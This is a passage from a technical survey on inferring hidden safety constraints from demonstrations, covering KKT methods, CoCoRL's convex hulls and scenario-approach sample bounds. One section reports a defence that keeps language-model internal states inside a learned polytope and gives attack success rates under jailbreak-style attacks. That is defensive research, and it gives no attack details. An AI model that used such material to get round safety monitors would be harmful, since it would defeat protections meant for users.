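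A locally optimal path satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a general form of the optimality equations in the diet model. Let x be the path, f the objective, and g(x, θ) ≤ 0 the hidden constraint with unknown parameters θ. Leaving out the terms for the known constraints, the conditions are:

- g(x, θ) ≤ 0, so the path obeys the constraint.
- λ ≥ 0, where λ is the strength with which the constraint pushes back on the path.
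- λ·g(x, θ) = 0, so the constraint pushes only where the path touches it.
- ∇f(x) + λ∇g(x, θ) = 0, so this push exactly cancels the pull of the objective.

In the two-step example, the gradient of the objective at the stop (1, 1) is (0, 4), so the objective pulls the stop straight down with strength 4. The obstacle constraint must push it straight up with the same strength, so λ = 4 and the obstacle has a horizontal edge at height 1. The conditions don't determine how far down the obstacle extends. An arbitrarily thin obstacle under (1, 1) would explain the path as well as a large box would, so no area is guaranteed unsafe. Under global optimality, the same path implied that a whole square was unsafe.

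Chou and colleagues prove that assuming demonstrations are globally optimal always lets an algorithm learn at least as much of the unsafe set as assuming they are locally optimal. The proof requires the algorithm to have every path with a lower objective value than the demonstrated one, and random sampling never finds them all. When the dynamics are complicated, good samples are hard to find, and the KKT method, which assumes only local optimality, can learn more in practice because it needs no samples.

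When the objective is uncertain, the program treats its weights as unknowns too, and certifies only the points that have the same status under every possible combination of weights and constraints. If horizontal and vertical movement have separate weights in the example, any positive vertical weight favors a lower stop, so the edge is still at height 1. If the vertical weight could be negative, the demonstrator might prefer long paths, and the detour could be explained without an obstacle.

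Chou and colleagues tested this with two families of objectives. The method certified nothing when the objective had two unknown weights that could be negative, but it recovered the obstacle completely when the objective had 20 unknown weights, all positive. The result therefore depends much more on whether any candidate objective could make the detour attractive in itself than on the number of unknown weights.

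The guaranteed sets are correct if the formula for the constraint is right and the demonstrations are locally optimal. The true parameters then satisfy the KKT conditions, so they are among the candidates, and anything that holds for every candidate is true. For imperfect demonstrations, the program minimises the total violation of the last two conditions. Chou and colleagues can't guarantee the result in that case, because there is no general relation between how much worse a path is than the best one and how badly it violates the conditions.

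The method performed well even without this guarantee. In one experiment, five human demonstrations in virtual reality showed a robot bartender how to deliver drinks without spilling them, hitting the furniture or coming too close to the customer. The program found the 15 unknown parameters in 17.2 seconds, and the guaranteed sets matched the true ones. The 2019 method did not identify the bar top and the cabinet as obstacles. It had to check 18 points on the arm for every sampled path, which limited the number of paths it could use.

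In a second experiment, a quadrotor had to avoid two buildings and stay within limits on its tilt, rotation speed and controls. These constraints had 23 parameters. Six demonstrations were enough to infer them, and solving took 19.4 seconds. The program started with one box for the buildings and added another when no solution existed. The 2019 method did worse on the buildings even though it was given the exact objective and the KKT method was given only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each weight.

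Some constraints, such as an elliptical barrier around glassware, reintroduce products of unknowns. Chou and colleagues replace each product with a single new unknown, which admits extra candidates. This can only shrink the guaranteed sets, so they remain correct. The program can no longer output the barrier, but it can determine whether a given point is safe, in 0.073 seconds on average. A planner that used the program for every check took 2 minutes to plan one path and 6 minutes to plan another.

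A planner can stay inside the guaranteed safe set or, if that set is too small to contain a path, only avoid the guaranteed unsafe set. The same group's uncertainty-aware planner, also from 2020, instead assigns probabilities to the undetermined region.

### Learned dynamics and imagined violations

The KKT method needs equations for the robot's motion, and the sampling methods need at least a simulator. Reinforcement learning methods can do without either, but they usually let the robot explore, which may violate the constraints being learned, or use recorded behaviour that includes violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only permitted demonstrations. One neural network learns from them to predict the robot's next state. Another gives each state a score, and states with positive scores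 are classed as forbidden.

The first of two training signals that shape the scores applies the KKT conditions to the demonstrated steps, so that the scores there stay at or below zero and the gradients of the constraint and the objective balance. Zhang and colleagues treat each step separately and drop the terms that link one step to the next. When they kept those terms, training broke down numerically on two tasks and gave poor results on the others.

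The second signal uses the 2018 deduction but replaces the known dynamics with a learned model. The method adds random noise to the controls from 24 consecutive demonstrated steps to make 64 variants, then predicts where each would lead. It keeps the variants that earn more reward than the demonstrated controls, and training raises their average score above a positive margin. The reward includes an estimate of what the robot could still earn after those steps. Without this estimate, a variant that made the robot lunge forward and then fall over would seem better than the demonstration.

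Neither signal works well alone. With only the imagined paths, the network rejected every recorded step in a separate data set on all five simulated-robot tasks. With only the KKT conditions, it accepted too many steps on four of the five. On average, the share of steps it accepted differed from the correct share by 53 percentage points with imagined paths alone, 23 with the KKT conditions alone, and 12 with both.

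The main comparison was with ICSDICE, a 2024 method by Quan and colleagues that also learns from recorded data but needs some recordings that may contain violations. In four simulated mazes, the new method's forbidden regions overlapped the true ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. The test marked the highest 15% of each method's scores as forbidden, so it compared the shape and position of the regions, not the score threshold for refusal. A planner using the new maps spent 4% to 9% of its time inside the true obstacles, compared with 14% to 21% using ICSDICE's maps. With the true map, the same planner spent up to 6% of its time there because it cut corners.

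The five robot tasks had hidden limits on speed, joint movement or position. The table shows the average number of steps that broke the limit in each 1,000-step run, and how many of the imagined paths that the method treated as forbidden contained a violation.

| Task and hidden limit | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, new method | Imagined paths with a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 100% |
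| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 100% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 92.2% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 95.3% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 100% |

The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To train the policies that produced these numbers, Zhang and colleagues also used 200,000 recorded steps that could include violations, after removing those that the learned constraint rejected. The method also depends on knowing the objective. When a network had to learn the reward as well, violations on the half-cheetah task rose to 133.5. Training that network to match the true reward's slopes reduced violations to 51.1, but this requires knowing the true reward.

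Zhang and colleagues prove that an imagined path with a higher total reward must break the constraint somewhere. The proof assumes a globally optimal demonstration, a perfect model of the dynamics and a perfect estimate of future reward, conditions they don't expect to hold exactly. On the hopper task, 7.8% of the paths the method treated as forbidden broke no rule. In the 2018 integer program, one such path could lead it to mark a safe cell as "guaranteed" unsafe or leave it without a solution. A neural network can average out a few wrong examples, but it gives a single boundary, not separate sets of points that are certainly safe and certainly unsafe.

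More of the guarantee holds when the form of the constraint is known and only one number must be estimated. Zhang and colleagues tested this case with a learned dynamics model and one demonstration for each of four robots. Two of the robots had to stay at or above a position of −3. The estimated limit was −2.98 for the half-cheetah and −2.05 for the ant. For a swimming robot that had to keep a minimum distance from an obstacle, the estimated square of that distance was 0.0484, and the true value was 0.04. For a quadcopter, the estimate was exact.

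All three errors were on the cautious side. Under the third KKT condition, a limit can push back only where the path touches it, so whenever the method detects a push, it places the limit at the most extreme state in the demonstration. If the robot obeyed the true limit, this estimate can't lie beyond it, however poor the dynamics model is. The ant's estimate is as reliable as the 7 tonnes on the bridge, because both mark how far a permitted example went. Assuming optimality adds the claim that everything below −2.05 is forbidden, which was wrong by almost a full unit for the ant.

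## Safe driving policies inferred from drivers with unknown goals

Most methods that learn constraints from behaviour over time take the reward as given. Chou and colleagues' methods require knowing a robot's objective, or at least a narrow range of possible objectives. Researchers who record cars at a junction know much less, because drivers don't state their goals. One may be turning left in a hurry and another turning right at leisure.

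*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), a method that assumes all the drivers obeyed the same limits but needs no information about their goals. It infers a set of safe driving policies that a car can use to pursue a goal none of the drivers had, such as going straight on.

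### Policies as points

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. A Markov decision process models a task in which the current situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Each step earns a reward, and the objective is the expected total reward, with less weight on later steps. A constrained Markov decision process adds constraint costs, such as 1 for each step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. A policy is safe if the expected total of each constraint cost is no higher than its threshold.

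The researcher knows neither the constraint costs nor the thresholds, but does choose a list of features, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that describe each step. A policy's feature expectations are the expected totals of these features:

f(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the situation and action at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before it, and no total can exceed 10.

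CoCoRL assumes that each constraint cost is a weighted sum of the features. If φⱼ is the vector of weights for constraint j and ξⱼ is its threshold, a policy π is safe exactly when φⱼ·f(π) ≤ ξⱼ for every j. Each policy then corresponds to a point f(π), and each hidden limit is a flat boundary, as in the diet model. If the task has finitely many situations and actions, the assumption doesn't exclude any constraint cost, because each situation-action pair can have its own feature. For driving, the researcher has to choose features that capture everything the limits depend on.

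Suppose a researcher records three drivers and measures, without discounting, the percentage of steps each spent speeding and the percentage each spent too close to another car. The results are (2, 2) for driver A, (14, 4) for driver B and (4, 12) for driver C.

### From safe drivers to inferred limits

CoCoRL builds its estimate from these points in four steps:

1. Estimate each demonstrator's feature expectations from recorded trips.
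2. Take the convex hull of the resulting points.
3. Write each flat side of the hull as a limit on an expected total.
4. Give these limits and the new reward to a standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning.

For the three drivers, the hull is a triangle. If u is the percentage of steps spent speeding and v the percentage spent too close, its sides are 4u + 5v ≤ 76, 6v − u ≥ 10 and 5u − v ≥ 8. A car that has to go straight on can look for the policy that earns the most reward within these limits. With many demonstrators the hull can have many sides, so Lindner and colleagues add points one at a time, each time taking the one furthest from the current hull, and stop when the next point is close enough to it. Leaving points out makes the region smaller and therefore more cautious.

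Earlier sections had to assume that the feasible set was convex. Here convexity follows from the constraints, because each one limits an expected total. Suppose a car flips a coin before each trip and then drives the whole way like B or like C. Its expected rates are the average of theirs, (9, 8). If B and C each keep an expected total at or below a threshold, the car does too, because its expected total is the average of theirs. The same holds for any weights and any number of drivers, so every policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe.

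A single coin flip has to determine the robot's route for the whole trip. If the robot chose again at every step whether to pass a pillar on the left or on the right, it could drive into the pillar. Obstacles like this do not break convexity because CoCoRL averages expected totals instead of positions.

CoCoRL would not certify the most careful driver, who never speeds and never gets too close, because that driver is at (0, 0), outside the triangle. The method is not told that limits on speeding are upper limits. A researcher who is sure that speeding less and keeping more distance never break a rule could extend the certified region downwards, as with doses to healthy organs.

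The inferred limits also carry over to new surroundings, as long as the true limits still apply to the same features with the same thresholds. A set of forbidden positions is harder to transfer because it can depend on a car's brakes, as *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* found. A limit on the rate of collisions means the same thing for any car, but a following distance that is safe on a dry road may be dangerous on ice.

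### What an average leaves open

A limit on an expected total does not restrict any single trip. Driver B, who speeds in 14% of steps on average, might speed briefly on every trip, or speed the whole way on about one trip in seven and never on the others. Both patterns have the same feature expectations, so CoCoRL treats them identically.

Such a guarantee can be weak. In Lindner and colleagues' driving experiment, one limit keeps collisions below 5% of steps. If trips last 20 steps, collisions must average less than one step per trip, so a driver who crashed briefly on nearly every trip could meet the limit.

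A stronger definition of safety, described in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), requires the total on every trip to stay within the threshold with probability 1. If B and C both meet this requirement, so does a car that flips a coin to choose which of them to imitate. But another policy with the same average rates might exceed the threshold on some trips, so being in the hull no longer proves that a policy is safe.

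An expected total can still control the chance of a violation if the researcher chooses the constraint cost for that purpose. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a trip of T + 1 steps and a permitted violation probability of δ. Each unsafe step has a constraint cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1), and each safe step has one of −δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, the total for a trip is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most 0, the average number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of any unsafe step can't exceed that average, so it is also at most δ.

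For a trip of 20 steps and a 1% limit on the chance of collision, this means an average of at most 0.01 collision steps per trip, or 0.05% of steps. The limit in the driving experiment was a hundred times looser. A policy can meet the 1% limit and still fail this test. For example, a policy that crashes on one trip in 200 and stays in collision for four steps has only a 0.5% chance of collision, but it averages 0.02 collision steps per trip.

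### The largest region that can be certified

Lindner and colleagues prove that no region larger than the hull can be certified as safe without further assumptions. If the true limits were the sides of the hull, which they might be, all the demonstrators would be safe and each could be the best possible for some goal, but every policy outside the hull would be unsafe. The hull is therefore the inner approximation of the safe set.

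Learning the drivers' goals would not enlarge the hull. If B's driving was the best among all safe policies, it was also the best within the hull, because the hull is part of the safe set. The hull therefore remains a possible safe set whatever the goals were. Likewise, the known objective had no effect on H in the diet record.

When the drivers' goals are unknown, the outer approximation contains every policy, however many drivers the researcher records. In the diet study, the researcher could rule out every day better than the best one observed because "better" had a known meaning. At the junction, B might have wanted to speed more and been unable to, or might not have wanted to. In the extreme case, the drivers care about nothing, so every safe policy is equally good for them and their choices are no evidence against any policy outside the hull.

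Lindner and colleagues recover an outer bound by also assuming that each demonstrator is optimal for their own goal and strictly prefers some demonstrated policies to others. A policy x is then certainly unsafe if one demonstrator's point is a weighted average of x and all the other demonstrators' points, with every weight positive.

The point (25, 1), for example, must be unsafe if B's goal gives each feature a fixed weight. B's point, (14, 4), is half of (25, 1) plus a quarter each of A's and C's points, so its value to B is the same weighted average of their values. If all three points were safe, none could be worth more to B than B's own choice, so all three would have to be worth exactly as much as that choice. But B strictly prefers some demonstrated policy to another, so the values can't all be equal.

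The unsafe points form a cone beyond each corner of the hull. Each cone begins at a permitted policy, not at a rejected plan as in the radiotherapy example. Much remains undetermined between the cones. A driver at (20, 10) speeds more than any of the three and is too close more often than A or B, but the data do not rule out this policy, because B may like speed and dislike being close to other cars. If the researcher knew that B was trying to maximise the sum of the two rates, they could conclude that (20, 10) is forbidden, since its sum is 30 and B's is 18.

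The cones are valid only if the drivers' goals depend on the same features used to build the hull. If B was choosing mainly between routes, and the hull uses only speeding and distance, B's point might not be on the boundary of the safe set. The inner approximation does not require this assumption.

### Why a penalty cannot replace a limit

Inverse reinforcement learning models behaviour with a reward function alone, so it must represent a hidden limit as a penalty. Lindner and colleagues show that this can fail even with perfect data.

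If a driver chooses between two streets every day, and a rule forbids drivers from using either street on more than half of their trips, the only safe policy is to choose each street half the time. To explain this behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning must give both streets the same reward, because otherwise the driver would always take the one with the higher reward. But if the rewards are the same, always taking the first street is just as good as splitting trips evenly, even though it breaks the rule.

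Adding a second driver rules out a shared penalty too. Suppose the first driver likes both streets equally, and the second likes the second street more by 1 point. Both obey the rule, so both use each street half the time. The penalty must be the same for both streets to explain the first driver, but 1 point higher on the second street to explain the second driver, so no single penalty explains both, even if the researcher knows each driver's rewards exactly. Limits can explain both drivers because they apply regardless of how much a driver would gain by breaking them.

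### How many drivers are enough

The hull is safe after a single demonstration, but it may be too small to contain a good policy for a new goal. Lindner and colleagues calculate how many demonstrators make this unlikely. They assume that the true safe set has at most N corners, that every goal gives the features fixed weights, and that new goals come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' goals. They also assume that every demonstrator is exactly optimal. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hull then contains a best safe policy for a new goal once the number of demonstrators k satisfies

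k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

If the safe set has 20 corners and δ is 0.05, then δ/N is 0.0025 and k is about 2,400.

Each goal has a best policy at some corner of the safe set, so the method fails only if no demonstrator has shown the new goal's corner. If a proportion p of goals favour a given corner, the chance that k demonstrators all miss it and the next goal needs it is p(1 − p)ᵏ. This is small for a rare corner, which is seldom needed, and for a common one, which somebody has probably shown. The theorem's figure is cautious, since the expression is less than 0.37/k for any p. The total for 20 corners is therefore less than 7.4/k, and about 150 demonstrators bring it below 0.05.

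The number of corners can grow very fast, typically in proportion to n^(d/2), where n is the number of constraints and d is the number of features. In Lindner and colleagues' tests on simple one-step problems, the method needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but extra constraints made no noticeable difference.

They also prove convergence for demonstrators who are only roughly optimal and choose better policies with higher probability, but the number of demonstrators required is impractically large. With four features, a discount factor of 0.9, 20 corners, δ = 0.05 and a rationality parameter of 1, the formula gives more than 10¹⁸. Unexpectedly, the required number also rises as the demonstrators become more rational, because the proof relies on the small chance of seeing each policy by accident.

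Neither result covers goals of a different kind from the demonstrators'. If all the demonstrators turn left or right, the formula does not give the chance that the hull contains a good policy for going straight. The hull is still safe, but only experiments can show whether it is useful for going straight.

### Grid worlds

Lindner and colleagues first tested the method on 10 × 10 grids in which a simulated agent earned rewards for reaching any of 20 goal cells. Four hidden constraints limited how often it could visit 10 other cells. They ran each test with 100 random seeds in three settings. In the first, the new goals resembled the demonstrators' goals. In the second, the goal cells were in new places. In the third, one in five of the demonstrators' actions, chosen at random, was replaced by an arbitrary one, while the new agent's moves always worked.

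CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three settings, and its rewards approached those of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. The comparison methods included three forms of inverse reinforcement learning. One averaged the rewards inferred from all the demonstrators, one split each inferred reward into a personal part and a shared penalty, and one was given the true rewards and learned only the penalty. Lindner and colleagues report that none of these methods learned safe policies, but a separate plot for the setting without transfer shows the first two becoming safe after enough demonstrations, though with lower rewards. In that plot, the method given the true rewards earned high rewards but broke the limits.

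The last comparison was an idealised form of imitation that stored the demonstrators' exact policies and picked the best one for each new goal. In the first two settings it matched CoCoRL exactly, just as the diet planner could do no better than repeat a past day. When the random errors disappeared, imitation became unsafe because the copied policies visited the restricted cells at different rates than before, whereas CoCoRL's limits applied to the rates themselves.

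### A simulated junction

The second experiment used a driving simulator with a four-way junction. Each simulated driver wanted to turn left, turn right or go straight on, and had random preferences about speed and heading. Four hidden limits applied to everyone:

| Event | Highest permitted share of steps |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the speed limit | 20% |
| Being too close to another car | 20% |
| Collision | 5% |
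| Leaving the road | 10% |

Lindner and colleagues again compared three settings, this time with five random seeds. In the first, the new driver had the same kinds of goal as the demonstrators. In the second, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new driver's goal was to go straight on. In the third, the new driver had the same kinds of goal as the demonstrators, but the other cars kept much shorter distances.

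With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies with high rewards, and it stayed safe throughout. Part of this safety came from a fallback in which the car stood still before the junction and earned no reward. The fallback applied when the search failed to find a policy inside the hull, as sometimes happened when the hull was small. The low violation rates alone would therefore overstate the method's performance. Lindner and colleagues also checked the policies that the search did find, and all of them obeyed the true limits.

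The policies from inverse reinforcement learning earned decent rewards and usually avoided crashes, since crashing reduced the reward anyway. But they often broke the speed limit and drove too close to other cars, because those limits conflicted with the drivers' goals. Violations became much more frequent when the goal changed. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size for the new reward. These methods also took about 20 hours per run, compared with about five for CoCoRL.

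Imitation did better than CoCoRL when the goals and the traffic stayed the same, since it had the demonstrators' exact policies and did not have to find its own. It did much worse when the car had to go straight, because it had only left and right turns to copy, and it became unsafe in more aggressive traffic.

The experiment left out two of the hardest parts of the real problem. The demonstrators were computer programs that obeyed the limits, not people, and Lindner and colleagues gave CoCoRL only the four features in the table, exactly those the hidden limits restrict. They note that inferring the limits from all nine features would also work but would need more, and more varied, demonstrations. Leaving out a relevant feature is worse, because a policy could then be inside the hull and still break a hidden limit on that feature, such as one on blocking pedestrians. Lindner and colleagues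 say the method's main limitation is that it needs a suitable list of features and assumes all demonstrations are safe. Estimating the rates from a limited number of trips also adds errors to the hull.

### Later methods without a certified region

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) also presents a method for learning shared limits from people with different unknown goals. The method sorts the demonstrations into groups, estimates a reward for each group, and looks for cells that, if forbidden, would make the behaviour of all the groups more likely. It was tested on small grids with two types of traveller, one preferring grass and the other rocks, and with water that neither could cross.

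On a 5 × 5 grid, the method's average squared error in identifying forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods designed for a single type of demonstrator. But little of this improvement seems to come from modelling two types of traveller. Over 50 runs, the method's error was 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. With two groups, about 13% of the cells it marked as forbidden were in fact allowed, including some ordinary cells that neither type of traveller had a reason to visit. CoCoRL would leave the status of such cells open.

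*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains a policy directly, without inferring a region. It keeps the estimated value of undemonstrated actions below that of demonstrated ones, and it assumes that rewards are observable.

### Fitted boundaries in language models

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), which shares two authors with CoCoRL, applies CoCoRL's geometry to language models. It represents each text as the list of numbers that a model computes internally at the end of the text, which has 4,096 entries in two of the three models tested. It uses texts labelled safe or unsafe to find a polytope, a region with flat sides, that contains the safe points and excludes the unsafe ones. While the model is writing, the method checks this internal state at each step and moves it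 back if it has left the polytope. Across nine kinds of attack designed to produce harmful answers, this reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, but Ministral-8B produced incoherent text under many attacks.

Chen and colleagues fit this polytope by minimising a loss that penalises safe examples outside it and unsafe examples inside it. An exact hull would be impractical to compute in thousands of dimensions, and a new text would almost never fall inside it, as with the radiotherapy plans described by too many measures. The best fit can leave errors of both kinds, and the polytopes classified between 84% and 91% of test examples correctly. A point in CoCoRL's hull is safe if the assumptions hold, whereas a point in the fitted polytope only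 resembles examples that somebody labelled safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous theory of how many examples such a fit needs. The right number of sides is also unsettled. Their defence improved with up to 20 or 30 sides, depending on the model. A follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), used a different internal description of the text and converged on two.

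## How many sampled decisions make an estimated region trustworthy

On the bridge with the unposted limit, the heaviest of the ten observed loads weighed 7 tonnes, so the inner estimate runs from 0 to 7. But a region built from ten loads may leave out much of what lorries normally carry. The violation probability measures this as the chance that a new decision from the same source falls outside the estimated region. Lindner and colleagues' formula for the number of drivers instead concerns whether the hull contains a best policy for a new goal.

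If the ten loads are independent draws from the same traffic, there is about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) that all of them fall below the weight that 26% of all loads exceed. So with 95% confidence, at most about 26% of future loads will weigh more than 7 tonnes, the heaviest load in the sample. The calculation assumes nothing else about the traffic, not even that the lorries obey the limit.

The 95% describes the procedure. If many observers each recorded ten loads, at least 95% of them would record a maximum that at most 26% of future loads exceed. A probability for the limit itself would be a posterior, which also requires a prior.

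More loads tighten the result quickly. With 59 loads the 26% falls to 5%, and with 299 it falls to 1%.

### Support points and the binomial tail

The relevant result is the simplest case of the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation under uncertain constraints. In *Uncertain Convex Programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) consider a problem with too many possible constraints to impose them all. They draw N constraints at random, solve the problem with only those, and show that the solution violates only a small fraction of the rest if N is large enough.

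Estimating a region fits this form. The unknowns are the numbers that describe the region, each recorded decision adds the constraint that the region must contain it, and the objective is to make the region as small as possible. For the bridge, the only unknown is the upper end u, which we minimise while keeping it at or above every recorded load.

A support point is a recorded decision whose removal would change the solution. In the bridge example, only the 7-tonne load is a support point. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) notes that a convex problem with d unknowns has at most d support points. An interval with two free ends therefore has at most two, and a box in n dimensions has at most 2n, one for each side.

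Let V be the violation probability of the solution. Campi and Garatti (2007), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*, gave a bound that no later result can improve without further assumptions:

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For the bridge, d = 1 and the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ.

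Now suppose that a researcher records 100 decisions and estimates the smallest interval that contains them. The chance that more than 5% of future decisions fall outside it is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.006 + 0.031 = 0.037

or about 3.7%. The smallest record that brings this chance below 5% has 93 decisions.

The bound is exact for what Campi and Garatti call fully supported problems, in which the number of support points always equals d. An interval is fully supported if no two decisions are ever identical. If the weighbridge rounds to the nearest tonne, several loads may tie at 7, and the true chance of a bad estimate is then lower than the formula gives. A box is not fully supported even without ties, because one decision can fix two sides, as a lorry with the most sand and the least gravel on record does. For boxes the formula is therefore an upper bound.

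For larger problems there is a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary, which Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, use to choose a sample size:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

With this many decisions, the chance that V exceeds ε is at most β. A box in 10 dimensions has 20 sides, so for ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05 the condition requires 920 decisions. The binomial sum itself requires only about 550, so it is worth computing when data are scarce.

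High confidence takes relatively few extra decisions, because β enters the formula only through a logarithm. Reducing β from 5% to one in a million raises the required number of decisions from 920 to 1,353, whereas halving ε doubles it.

By the same formula, a box around the diet record's 26 foods would need 2,200 days, but the record has only 100. A counting argument bounds the average violation probability. If 101 days are independent draws, each is equally likely to be the last. The last day falls outside the box around the other 100 only if it is a support point of the box around all 101, and there are at most 52 of those. The average violation probability could be as high as 52/101, or about half. For the bridge, the same count gives 1/11, or 9%, so the 26% includes a large allowance for an unlucky record. *On the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs*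 (2009) derives the exact average with a similar count.

### Counting vertices after the fact

A convex hull has no fixed number of unknowns. Its support points are its vertices, and their number depends on the data, so the researcher can't set d in the binomial sum before seeing the record.

Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, base the bound on the observed number k instead. They treat the estimate as a form of data compression, since the vertices alone are enough to rebuild the hull. Their main condition is that deleting any decisions other than the vertices leaves the same vertices, which is true of every hull. With confidence 1 − δ, the violation probability is then at most the value of α that solves

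(δ/N) Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − α)⁻⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ = 1, summed over m from k to N − 1

When k = N the bound is 1, which is no guarantee at all.

If a hull of 2,000 decisions has 100 vertices, or 5% of the record, the equation gives a bound of about 6.6% at 95% confidence. If the researcher had known beforehand that there could never be more than 100 support points, the binomial sum would have given 5.8%. The first bound is higher because the count comes from the data.

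In the radiotherapy example with 50 plans and 60 unrelated measures, every plan is normally a vertex, so k = N and the hull has no guarantee. The diet record has 100 days and 26 foods, and most of its days are probably vertices too.

A high vertex count is also positive evidence that the hull covers little. Campi and Garatti also prove a lower bound on the violation probability under extra conditions, including that no decision ever occurs twice. The upper and lower bounds both approach k/N as the record grows.

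Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, have since proved that the upper bound can approach k/N at the rate 1/√N, as fast as an opinion poll approaches the true share of voters. This result is about large samples, and for 2,000 decisions and 100 vertices the formula in their proof gives 11.3%, a looser bound than the older equation's 6.6%.

### Why coverage collapses as the quantities multiply

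Efron observed that the expected share of recorded decisions that are vertices equals the expected probability outside the hull of one decision fewer:

E[Vₙ]/n = E[Dₙ₋₁]

Here Vₙ is the number of vertices of the hull of n decisions, and Dₙ₋₁ is the chance that a new decision falls outside the hull of n − 1 decisions. The relation follows from the same argument that gave 1/11 for the bridge, because a decision is a vertex exactly when it lies outside the hull of all the others.

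The identity concerns averages, but Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, show that the two quantities also stay close in a single record. The mean squared difference between Vₙ/n and Dₙ is at most (6d + 7)/n in d dimensions. In their example, 100 points spread evenly over a rectangle of area 8 have a hull with 15 vertices and an area of 7.266, so the estimated probability outside the hull is 15% and the true probability is 9%. In ten dimensions, the bound guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 only with 6,700 or more decisions, although the errors in their two- and three-dimensional simulations were well below the bound.

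Efron's identity relates coverage to the number of vertices. For points spread evenly over a disc, Rényi and Sulanke proved that the number of vertices grows in proportion to N^(1/3), so the share outside the hull shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/3). For a d-dimensional ball, Garatti and Campi give the number of vertices as proportional to N^((d−1)/(d+1)), so the share outside shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/(d+1)). The table shows the factor by which the number of decisions must grow to halve that share.

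| Quantities per decision | Increase in decisions needed to halve the share outside |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 4 times |
| 10 | 45 times |
| 15 | 256 times |
| 26 | about 11,600 times |

The figure for 15 quantities matches the one Simar and Wilson's rates gave for data envelopment analysis, which also estimates a convex set from the inside.

Bárány and Larman showed in 1988 that when N points are drawn uniformly at random from any convex set, the average share of the set that their hull misses is of the same order as the share covered by all the pieces that a single flat cut can remove and that each hold at most 1/N of the set. These pieces lie near the surface, as does most of the set in high dimensions. For example, the outermost tenth of the radius holds 19% of a disc but 65% of a ball in ten dimensions.

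A similar argument applies to a single option, such as one menu. If a flat cut can separate the menu from all but a share α of people's decisions, the hull of N sampled decisions misses the menu with probability at least (1 − α)ᴺ, because it misses whenever no sampled decision falls on the menu's side. With α = 1% and 100 decisions, that probability is at least about 37%. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) also bounds the probability from above, using the smallest α that any cut achieves. The upper bound is uninformative until N exceeds d/α, where d is the number of quantities in each decision. For ten quantities and α = 1%, that threshold is 1,000 decisions.

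How fast coverage improves also depends on how people's decisions are distributed. If they follow a bell curve in two dimensions, the number of hull vertices grows only as the square root of ln N, and the hull soon contains nearly all new decisions. If they lie on a circle, every decision is a vertex, and the hull never contains a new one, however many are sampled. The circle case can arise in practice because people who optimise different goals within a curved feasible set all choose points on its boundary. If the set instead has flat sides and a few corners, their decisions collect at the corners, and the hull contains them all once each corner has been observed.

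### Leaving out extreme decisions

One wrong record can greatly widen an interval or a hull, as the clerk's error did to the bakeries' bounds. A researcher can protect the estimate by discarding the most extreme decisions, and the number discarded, r, controls how conservative the estimate is. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* extends the scenario guarantee to solutions found after removing some of the sampled constraints, though each removal weakens the guarantee.

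Suppose the observer of the bridge discards the heaviest load and uses the second heaviest as the limit. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the share of future loads above the limit rises from 26% to 39%. With 100 loads, the bound is 3.0% if the observer discards none, 4.7% if they discard one and 10.2% if they discard five.

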